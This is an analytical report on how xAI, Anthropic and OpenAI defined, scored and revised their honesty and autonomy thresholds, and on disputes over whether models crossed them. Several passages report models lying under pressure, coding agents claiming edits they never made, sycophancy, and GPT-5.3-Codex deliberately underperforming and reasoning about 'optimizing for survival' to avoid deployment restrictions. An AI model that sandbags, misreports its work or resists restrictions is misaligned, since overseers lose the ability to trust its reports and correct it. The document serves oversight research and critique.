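The 50% figure is older than the August framework. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, left the limit as "X%" and gave 50% as an example. The draft cited MASK under an earlier title, and the benchmark's paper didn't come out until March, so xAI had probably seen an early version. Grok-2's rate in that paper was 63%, above the example limit, and Grok 4 was still months from release, so the number doesn't look tailored to either model.

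xAI adopted the number later, when it had Grok 4's result. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in July that the model was already out. The framework and the Grok 4 card both carry the date 20 August, and the card gives a lie rate of 43%. If xAI had set a limit of 40%, it would have had to fix or withdraw a model that people were already using.

Grok 4's 43% lie rate also depended on an instruction to be honest, which xAI had added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. xAI said the instruction lowered the rate but did not report the rate without it. A similar instruction later cut the lie rate of a related model, Grok 4 Fast, by 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the mode. An effect of that size would put Grok 4 at 52–69% without the instruction, which is over the limit. Testing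 the model with the instructions that customers get is still reasonable.

A better reason for suspicion is that xAI kept the draft's limit on lying, which Grok 4 met, but dropped its example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. Grok 4 exceeded all six when xAI tested it without safeguards. On a virology test, for instance, it scored 60% against a limit of 15%.

An innocent explanation is that the six limits may have made sense only for a model with its safeguards on, since GPT-4 had already scored 82% on a biology test for which the draft suggested a limit of 65%. In August xAI replaced the six limits with one on how often a model answers restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also dropped the draft's limits on a model's values, including one on whether the model would resist changes to those values. The Grok 4 card has no results for the limits on values, so outsiders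 can't tell whether the model would have met them.

### Models over the limit

The lie rates in xAI's cards, set against the limit, are:

| Model | Date of card | Lie rate | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Met |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Exceeded |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Met |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | Exceeded |
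| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Met |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Met |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Met |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (revised scoring) | No limit |
| Grok 4.6 | 17 August 2026 (revised) | 1.90% (revised scoring) | No limit |

xAI exceeded the limit within six days of publishing it. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company reported the 71.9% rate without mentioning the limit. It suggested that safety training had contributed, by teaching the model to answer any request that didn't clearly express a prohibited purpose. It also argued that the result raised no serious concerns, because it didn't expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. Yet it had run the honesty test precisely because people could use the model that way. The limit's wording made no exception for coding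 models, and a coding agent has plenty to lie about, such as whether it ran the tests.

Grok 4 Fast lets users skip the reasoning step to get faster answers, and in that mode its lie rate was over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contradicts itself about whether the company had built an honesty instruction into the product. Adding such an instruction lowered the lie rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the faster mode would have been over the limit with or without the instruction. xAI advised developers who cared about truthfulness to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves.

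Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. On 1,000 questions, a rate of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the model could easily have failed on a fresh set of similar questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training lowered the model's lie rate. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4.

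### Criticism of the limit

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It described a model that lies under pressure as less worrying than one that has secret goals and behaves well so that people will trust it. Such a model could get an excellent score on MASK. The post also argued that a 50% limit was far too high even for a relevant test. When the blog republished the criticism a week later, its author had received no reply from xAI and heard no disagreement.

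In the framework, xAI acknowledged that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. xAI said that it also monitored Grok's public replies on the social network X, but MASK was the only evidence of deception for which it set a limit.

The limit didn't stop xAI from releasing the model, but anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that the model had failed the company's own test. If the rule had instead allowed the release of models whose overall risk seemed acceptable, the same release would not have broken it.

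### How the measure changed in 2026

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, repeated the limit word for word. xAI wrote this version to comply with California's act, which requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, so exceeding the limit could now have had legal consequences.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification, and called the model significantly more honest than Grok 4. It gave Grok 4 the same 43% as before, so xAI either compared scores from two different tests or retested Grok 4 and got the same result. Leaving out Grok 4.1 hid the earlier setback but also made the improvement look smaller. The card gave no rate for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's prompts interfered with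 the copies' instructions. Outsiders therefore could not check that mode against the limit.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops the limit. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework also drops the numerical limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions, so xAI wasn't singling out honesty. It borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice, and xAI may have rewritten the framework to match that code.

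Eight days later xAI launched Grok 4.5, which Musk described as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on 14 July with the 0.67% lie rate. In its new test, which it called MASK-Rectified, xAI no longer counted an answer as a lie if the model was obviously role-playing. The company described the result as a "release indicator" rather than a pass or fail.

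There is a good case for the new scoring, which is closer to the definition xAI had used all along, since an actor doesn't intend the audience to believe the lines. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also criticised MASK for labelling fiction as lies. But MASK often gives the model a role, so excusing role-play could remove much of what the test measures. The card doesn't explain how the grader decides whether role-play is obvious.

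xAI also didn't report Grok 4.5's rate under the old scoring, which makes the improvement impossible to interpret. Suppose the model would still have scored 27%. The new rule must then have excused about 39 of every 40 lies. If the rule excused none, the model lied only a fortieth as often as Grok 4.20. Grading the same answers both ways would have shown how much of the drop came from the model.

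xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.90% on MASK, nearly three times Grok 4.5's 0.67%. There was no longer a limit on this rate. xAI revised the card five days after its original date and listed MASK among the corrected results. The revised card omits the earlier figure, so readers can't tell whether the correction raised or lowered the rate.

### Other measures in the same cards

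xAI's cards contain other tests that bear on honesty, and these can give very different impressions of the same model. For Grok 4.20 the company measured sycophancy in two ways. One test, from Anthropic, adds a wrong suggestion to a factual question and counts how often the model changes its answer. The rate was 4%. xAI's own test takes a question about UFOs, for example, and compares the model's replies to a user who believes in aliens and one who doesn't. The replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs. In the Grok 4.5 card, the only result labelled sycophancy came from a test with misleading suggestions, and it was 0.01%.

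xAI also measured overconfidence on a set of very hard questions, using the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The error fell from 58% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.20. On questions that models mostly get wrong, though, better knowledge alone can reduce the error. If a model is always 90% confident, raising its accuracy from 30% to 50% cuts the gap from 60 points to 40 without making it any more modest. The Grok 4.5 card has no such test, even though the previous result was a clear improvement.

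The most useful addition for a coding model was FalseClaimBench, an internal test in the Grok 4.5 card. It compares an agent's account of its work with the state of the files, which catches agents that report edits they never made or commands they never ran. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. The comparison favors xAI, which designed and ran the test. But 84% is also much less reassuring than a lie rate of 0.67%, and it concerns the work that xAI was selling the model to do. The contents of the Grok 4.6 card no longer list the test.

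### Whether xAI chose favourable definitions

Excluding role-play is the clearest change in xAI's favour, because fewer answers can now count as lies. Removing the limit also helped the company, since a bad result no longer conflicts with a published promise. In both cases, xAI stopped publishing the information readers would need to apply the old standard to its new models.

But the company didn't need either change to get Grok 4.5 past the limit, unless the model was much less honest than its predecessor, Grok 4.20, which had scored 27%. The limit was also gone two weeks before the card with the new scoring came out. A wish to look honest to customers, or a sincere belief that the old scoring was wrong, would explain the new scoring better than a wish to avoid a safeguard.

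xAI also published many results that made its models look bad. Besides the two rates over the limit, it printed Grok 4.1's lie rate next to Grok 4's better one, and did the same for sycophancy, which had risen from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The Grok 4.20 card includes an automated audit in which another AI system pressures the model to misbehave. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. A company that chose every measure for its result would have left these out.

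Model cards contain only the measures that a company decided to publish, so they don't show what else it tried or why it rejected the alternatives. xAI may have run Grok 4.5 on the original MASK and disliked the result, or it may never have run that test. It may also have tried several rules for excusing role-play, or only one.

### How other developers' measures differ

xAI's limit on lying was unusual. OpenAI and Google have also published criteria related to deception, but theirs measure different things and leave more to judgement:

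| Developer | What it assesses | Out of | Cut-off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers that contradict the model's belief | All MASK questions | Below 50% | Condition for release, not always followed |
| xAI, July 2026 | The same, except obvious role-play | Questions derived from MASK | None | "Release indicator" |
| OpenAI, governance framework | How readily the model deceives | No set number of cases | Descriptions of three tiers | A risk tier that OpenAI calls exploratory |
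| Google, tests of Gemini 3 Pro | Ability to act stealthily | Four challenges | None stated in advance | Below the capability level, the risk counts as acceptable |

xAI measured a propensity and Google a capability, so the same model could get opposite verdicts from them. A clumsy model that lies in 60% of MASK cases and solves none of the stealth challenges would have failed xAI's test and passed Google's. A model that never lies on MASK but solves all four challenges would have done the reverse. OpenAI's tiers combine the two, since they consider both how much prompting a model needs before it deceives and how well it understands its situation.

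Apollo Research's definition of covert action, used on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, covers strategic omissions, so it is stricter about silence than xAI's rule. But xAI's rule doesn't require a strategy, so unlike Apollo's definition, it also covers an agent that contradicts its belief out of habit.

Anthropic's staged scenarios, such as those that give a model a chance to blackmail someone, test conduct more than truthfulness. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone and still misreport its work. Anthropic withheld some of these results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the tests. xAI had a similar worry about its MASK scores but published them, which let outsiders check them, though the scores may not be reliable.

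## How developers rewrote their autonomy thresholds

Anthropic has rewritten its main threshold for autonomy five times since 2023. The company dates each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that contains the threshold, and lists the changes at the end. Outsiders can therefore compare each new wording with what Anthropic's models could do at the time. Three of the five rewrites made the threshold harder to reach, and none clearly made it easier:

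| Version | Date | What a model must be able to do | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Succeed at half of a list of tasks related to replication | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically speed up scaling | Harder |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two things, now as separate levels | Same bar, different consequences |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Harder |
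| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replace all research staff, or double progress compared with no AI help | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replace all research staff, or double progress compared with two baselines | Harder |

### From replication to research

The 2023 threshold concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means that a model can copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and keep itself running. A model that succeeded at half of the listed tasks would automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced the tasks, which it called placeholders, before it changed the policy, even though the rule seemed to leave little room for judgement. It later acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring it to update the text as well, and said that the new tasks were a better test.

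In October 2024, Anthropic demoted this threshold to a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but not to the safeguards themselves. In the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities called for stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered. A model would reach the new threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic, or dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it.

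Doing a whole job is a much higher bar than completing half of a list of tasks that each take an expert two to eight hours. But the 2024 version also shifted the burden of proof onto Anthropic. If the company couldn't argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Unclear evidence alone could therefore trigger safeguards.

Version 2.1 split the two halves of the threshold into separate levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the entry-level job. Anthropic would then need security against theft by non-state attackers and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. A model would reach the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause the speed-up, and Anthropic would then need at least security against theft by states.

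Anthropic also set a number for the upper level. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, effective training compute grew by a factor of about 35 a year, the product of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements made after training. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, a factor of 35², or about 1,200. Anthropic rounded this to 1,000.

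Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left both levels unchanged but narrowed the security safeguard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at the lower level came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from within, and so didn't depend on anyone stealing the model.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against the lower level in November 2025. It had decided in advance that a model scoring below the cut-offs on its automated tests clearly couldn't do a researcher's job, and that one scoring above them needed a closer look. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a suite of small research tasks, where the cut-off was 0.6. On another task, it sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 16.5, where the cut-off was 4.

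The checkpoint had its own test, a set of 45 software problems that each take more than an hour. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of them, just short of the half it needed. The model therefore missed the cut-off for the easier threshold but reached the cut-offs on most tests for the harder one, which shows that, on these tests, a model doesn't necessarily pass the easier threshold first.

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so the company asked its staff to assess it. Eighteen employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool, each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic decided to count the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below a factor of 3. None thought the model had crossed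 the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate of the productivity gain was a factor of 2.

These employees knew the model better than almost anyone outside the company could, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic gave further reasons for the verdict, including that the model would struggle to stay on course over several weeks or to collaborate like a junior colleague. These weaknesses are plausible, but no test in the system card measured them.

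Because of this verdict, Anthropic did not have to write the full case about the model's goals, although it said it could have made one at least as strong as the case it had published for Claude Opus 4. It also promised to write such cases, which it calls sabotage risk reports, for all later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. That way it could comply with its policy without deciding whether each model had crossed the threshold.

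### How it cleared Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded the cut-offs on most of the automated tests. In one, which involved making a piece of low-level code run faster, it achieved a speed-up of 427 times. Anthropic had estimated that 300 times would take a human expert 40 hours. The company said the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and it based its decision mainly on another staff survey, which differed from the first in several ways:

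| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| What they judged | Whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher | Whether it could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools |
| Cut-off set in advance | Yes | No |
| Initially said yes | None reported | 5 |
| Final result reported by Anthropic | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
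| Median productivity gain | 100% | 100% |

The new question was more cautious because a model could count as a replacement based on tools that didn't exist yet. Three respondents thought this likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

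Anthropic did not report contacting any of the eleven who had said no. Some of them might also have misread the question or changed their minds, but a follow-up limited to the alarming answers could only reduce their number.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It considered the selective follow-up a minor problem. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. In its original review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen who thought the model unlikely to qualify and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

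METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw no chance would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. It also criticised the framing, because the survey's title referred to the safety level at stake and the key question sat in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

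Under the previous survey's rule, the follow-up did not decide the verdict. Five of the 16 respondents (31%) said yes, which is less than half, and the median gain was again below a factor of 3. But the survey was too small to settle the matter. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the share of all technical staff who would have said yes could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, which limited METR's independence, though Anthropic requested no redactions.

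In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that showing a model had not crossed the threshold now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published the *Sabotage Risk Report* it had promised, which put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Opus 4.6 also already had the necessary security, so Anthropic had done roughly what its policy called for when a model crossed the threshold. If staff had bent the definition to clear the model, they would have gained little beyond being able to say that it hadn't crossed.

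### The threshold moves in 2026

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that near-future models could, with high probability, cross the entry-level-researcher threshold. It dropped that threshold the same month in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and keeps only a version of the upper level. A model reaches that level when Anthropic determines that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

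This made the threshold harder to cross in two ways. A model that could do one junior employee's job no longer crossed it unless it also transformed the pace of the field. The burden of proof also shifted, because a model now crosses the threshold once Anthropic determines that it has, whereas previously Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. This shift could matter a lot in close cases such as Opus 4.6, when Anthropic described itself as being in "a gray zone" without a clear margin.

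The consequences of crossing a threshold also became looser. Anthropic now presents the strongest protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of AI development.

However, Anthropic kept some of the scrutiny that came with the lower level. The 2026 policy has a separate threshold for models that have wide access to sensitive systems and "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and concealing it. It recommends a strong argument that these models won't carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects. A model could reach that threshold long before it could do a researcher's entire job. Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whichever thresholds its models have crossed.

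### What counts as doubling progress

Readers soon noticed that the February wording could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the first reading and explicitly rejects the second. The first is harder to meet because progress also depends on things such as computing power. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace of progress.

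The choice mattered because the median respondent in both staff surveys had estimated a productivity gain of exactly 100%. Under the reading Anthropic rejected, those estimates put Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 right at the threshold. Anthropic had the survey results when it decided what the threshold meant, so more than any other change in the policy's history, this one fits the suspicion that the company chose a favourable definition.

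There is also good evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic's 2025 definition was already about growth in effective compute rather than productivity, so the April wording restored an old meaning. The February text also refers to "AI progress", which most people would take to mean better AI. And METR's doubts about whether staff can estimate their own productivity apply equally to high estimates.

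Anthropic made other changes in the April version. Models could now also reach the threshold by being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This can only make the threshold easier to reach, but it adds little because models that could replace these staff would almost certainly speed up progress as well. Anthropic also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, which makes doubling easier if that rate is lower than the historical one. Finally, it required that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

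Anthropic gave inconsistent accounts of how much it had changed. It said in its online log that neither update significantly altered the substance of the policy, but in the policy's own list of changes it described them as mostly clarifications and acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Anthropic revised the threshold again three months later. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

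Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capabilities once grew ninefold a year without AI help, that this growth would by now have slowed to threefold a year, and that AI assistance keeps it at ninefold. Ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which meets the April version's requirement. The July version also requires progress at twice the old pace, which would be 81-fold growth a year, so ninefold growth falls far short.

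Anthropic described almost exactly this case when it explained the change. It argued that if AI only makes up for a slowdown, the trend might well continue rather than accelerate, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, but a company in that situation would depend heavily on its models for research while its policy treated them as below the threshold. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

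### The verdict in August

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic said the threshold had still not been met. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

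If that estimate is right, the rewrites of April and July didn't change the August verdict. A research speedup of less than two times would fall short even under the productivity reading, and would be unlikely to double the progress that depends on research. But the estimate is hard to check, and other measures of the company are higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The figures are therefore eight times for code, two times for the median employee with an older model, and less than two times for research as a whole.

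A developer can avoid these difficulties for a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sound if Anthropic was right that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, which is the harder judgement.

### OpenAI's categories and its research intern

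In 2025, OpenAI split up the autonomy category of its 2023 framework. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with levels that require safeguards. Long-range autonomy became a research category, which OpenAI studies but has not set such levels for. This removed the threshold for long-range autonomy, so it no longer triggers safeguards on its own. It can still matter in combination with other abilities, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had good reason to separate these abilities, but it could have given each one its own threshold.

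OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern" suggests a level of seniority but doesn't specify which tasks the system must do, how often it must succeed or how much help it may have. It is also not a level in the 2025 framework, where the lower threshold for self-improvement refers to a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI can therefore announce that it has built an intern without saying how close its models are to requiring safeguards.

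OpenAI published figures in November that make the claim easier to assess. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A month after the announcement, OpenAI therefore had an intern if the definition requires completing a third of such tasks alone, but not quite if it requires half, although the agents exceeded half on some kinds of work.

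### An outside measure

METR measures autonomy by a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and test how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In November 2026, METR reported that the leading public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

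METR also had to make choices, including its 50% success rate. That rate suits comparisons between models but is far below what an employer would accept from a person working alone. If a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, and it succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, the same model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours and 90% of the time on three-hour tasks.

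The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check. OpenAI's agents also succeeded close to 50% of the time, but on tasks of two to four hours. The two results don't necessarily involve the same models, and a researcher's everyday requests are probably vaguer than METR's tasks and harder to grade. Still, if a rule required safeguards once a model could do a full day's work half the time, they would be required under METR's tasks but not OpenAI's.

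METR's choices differ from a developer's mainly in who benefits from them. METR has no model to release, and it applies the same procedure to competing companies' models, so it can't easily adjust the measure to suit one company. But a time horizon doesn't include a level at which a model becomes dangerous, so someone would still have to choose one.

### Learning or retreat

SaferAI, which assessed 12 safety frameworks, called Anthropic's 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced precise thresholds with more qualitative ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticised the 2026 rewrite as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". On this view, a threshold doesn't constrain a company that can redefine it as its models approach it, even if the company has good reasons each time.

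Anthropic defends the changes by saying it wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure these abilities. In 2024 it argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The case of Opus 4.6 supports this. The model exceeded most of the cut-offs, yet METR, with its own evidence, agreed that it couldn't automate research. METR also pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up progress while humans still set the direction of research. A threshold based on the pace of progress would catch that speed-up, which one based on fully replacing a researcher could miss.

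*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, took a position between the two. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

If companies revised their thresholds only because they had learned more about the dangers, some revisions should have made thresholds easier to reach, since a company that misjudges a danger can set its threshold too high as well as too low. No revision to an autonomy threshold clearly did this. One biology revision partly did. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons referred to catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19, and the revised version covers comparable ones. But the same revision requires the model to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so the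 new threshold isn't clearly lower overall.

Anthropic could have made its reasons easier to judge by continuing to report on the old threshold alongside the new one. It already had a survey question about entry-level researchers and two sets of answers for comparison. In February 2026, its policy stopped requiring it to decide whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. Over the following months, Claude came to write most of the company's code.

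## Public disputes over whether a threshold was reached

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a rating it had not given any earlier model. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out a safeguard that the rating required. OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the rule. The two sides disagreed about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the next column.

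### One clause, two readings

A table in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cyber capability, the safeguards include some "meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to protect against a model that works against OpenAI itself, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but the risk column describes models that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get around restrictions such as monitoring and leave OpenAI unable to track other risks.

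OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading the model didn't need the safeguards.

On the other reading, OpenAI fell short by its own account. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only by reviewing it afterward, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework calls for.

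On the text alone, the critics have the better case, though the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The danger in the risk column depends on autonomy, and OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. But the safeguards column contains its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have put the autonomy condition there too. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI might make in a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should argue a lack of autonomy in the report, with evidence, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report.

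Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported two further arguments from the Midas Project. The group said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI answered that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that the company's own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

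OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model, when it already knew the cyber rating and the limits of its monitoring. That timing fits the suspicion that it chose a favourable definition, but the words "in conjunction with" had been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI did not invent the condition for this model.

### Two standards of proof in one system card

OpenAI's interpretation helped its case only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI used a different standard of proof for autonomy than for hacking.

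OpenAI tests hacking with three benchmarks, each with a cut-off, and considers high scores on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, the two models scored 90% and 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. The company decided it could no longer rule out High capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse.

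For autonomy, OpenAI had neither a robust test nor a cut-off. It could not have ruled this ability out either, but it treated the ability as absent because it had no evidence of it. Applying either standard to both properties would have given a different overall result:

| Standard of proof | Hacking | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards required on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present unless ruled out | High | Present | Misuse and misalignment |
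| Absent unless shown | Below High | Absent | Neither |
| OpenAI's combination | High | Absent | Misuse only |

The combination is harder to defend because the two properties overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating attacks from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as acting alone for long enough to realise a High threat, and gives a cyberattack as its example. A model that could automate such attacks could probably do most of what long-range autonomy requires, though the definition also includes tricking people when an attack depends on it. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out end-to-end automation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, describing the model as the company's first "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

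The system card also contains evidence of autonomy outside the passage about autonomy. In the cybersecurity results, OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through long simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, the outside security firm, sometimes had to restart the model because it had given up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions.

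Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model might be hiding it.

OpenAI can defend the difference between the two standards. "We cannot rule it out" is true of almost any ability that nobody can measure, so a company that acted on it every time would have to treat every model as dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took precautions only after the model passed cut-offs the company had chosen beforehand. But under this approach, a company that sets no cut-off for a dangerous ability never has to take precautions against it. In 2025, the blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to OpenAI making long-range autonomy a research category,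 arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and needed tracking at the top level.

### What California's law requires

The complaint mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

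Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law lets a company change its plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. California requires a company to follow the definition it has published, even if another would be better. OpenAI could therefore have avoided most of the dispute by publishing its clarification before it released the model.

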